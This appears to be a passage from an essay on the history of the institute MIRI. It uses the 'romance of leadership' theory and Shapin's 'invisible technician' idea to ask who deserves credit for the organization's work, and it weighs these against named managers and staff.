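In *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich asked why people remain so attached to the idea of leadership when research had failed to show that leaders matter as much as everyone assumes. They suspected that people use the idea largely to make sense of organizations. According to a much later paper with the same main title, by Hammond, Schyns and colleagues, Meindl's team examined press coverage, academic journals and students' interest in the subject, and ran three experiments. They concluded that people give leaders too much responsibility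 for results and too little to employees, the industry and outside events. The tendency was strongest when an organization did extremely well or extremely badly.

This predicts that readers who think of Yudkowsky as the leader will credit him with whatever the institute did, and that people who know who the managers were will overrate their influence. Reason's praise of Emerson, the wiki's statement that Muehlhauser turned MIRI around, and the tendency to blame Vassar for the theft could all be examples.

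The theory is hard to reconcile with most of the published histories, which leave out the official leaders. It is also mainly about businesses, where the chief executive may be one person among thousands. In a charity with five employees, one manager can do much of the administration personally, so crediting that manager with it may be accurate.

A later extension of the theory has not held up well. In 1987 Meindl and Ehrlich gave 111 business students a fact sheet about a company and varied the explanation for its results. Students who read that its leaders were responsible thought the company more profitable and less risky than students who read about its workers, its market or government regulation. Hammond and colleagues ran four studies, the first two of them close copies of the original, and their results did not support that finding. These results do not affect the 1985 claim about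 misplaced credit, but they remove one reason to suspect that donors thought better of the institute just because they associated its success with a remarkable person.

### Invisible technicians

*The Invisible Technician* (Shapin, 1989) describes how assistants did much of the physical work of the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle's experiments, though the published reports rarely name them. If the same is true of the institute, readers will see the essays and papers but not the people whose work made them possible.

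This fits the operations staff well. It also fits the remote researchers who did most of the work on Muehlhauser's papers in 2012. They were less visible than Muehlhauser, a manager whom most histories overlook.

The comparison with Boyle and his assistants fits the Atkinses badly. Boyle was rich, paid his assistants and told them what to do, whereas the Atkinses paid Yudkowsky and sat with him on the institute's board. Emerson and Muehlhauser, who came later, were senior managers, not assistants. Muehlhauser also wrote constantly, and his posts are the main reason so much is known about his reforms.

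Labenz most resembles the technicians Shapin describes. Much of what is known about her work comes from what she told a wiki's editors more than ten years later.
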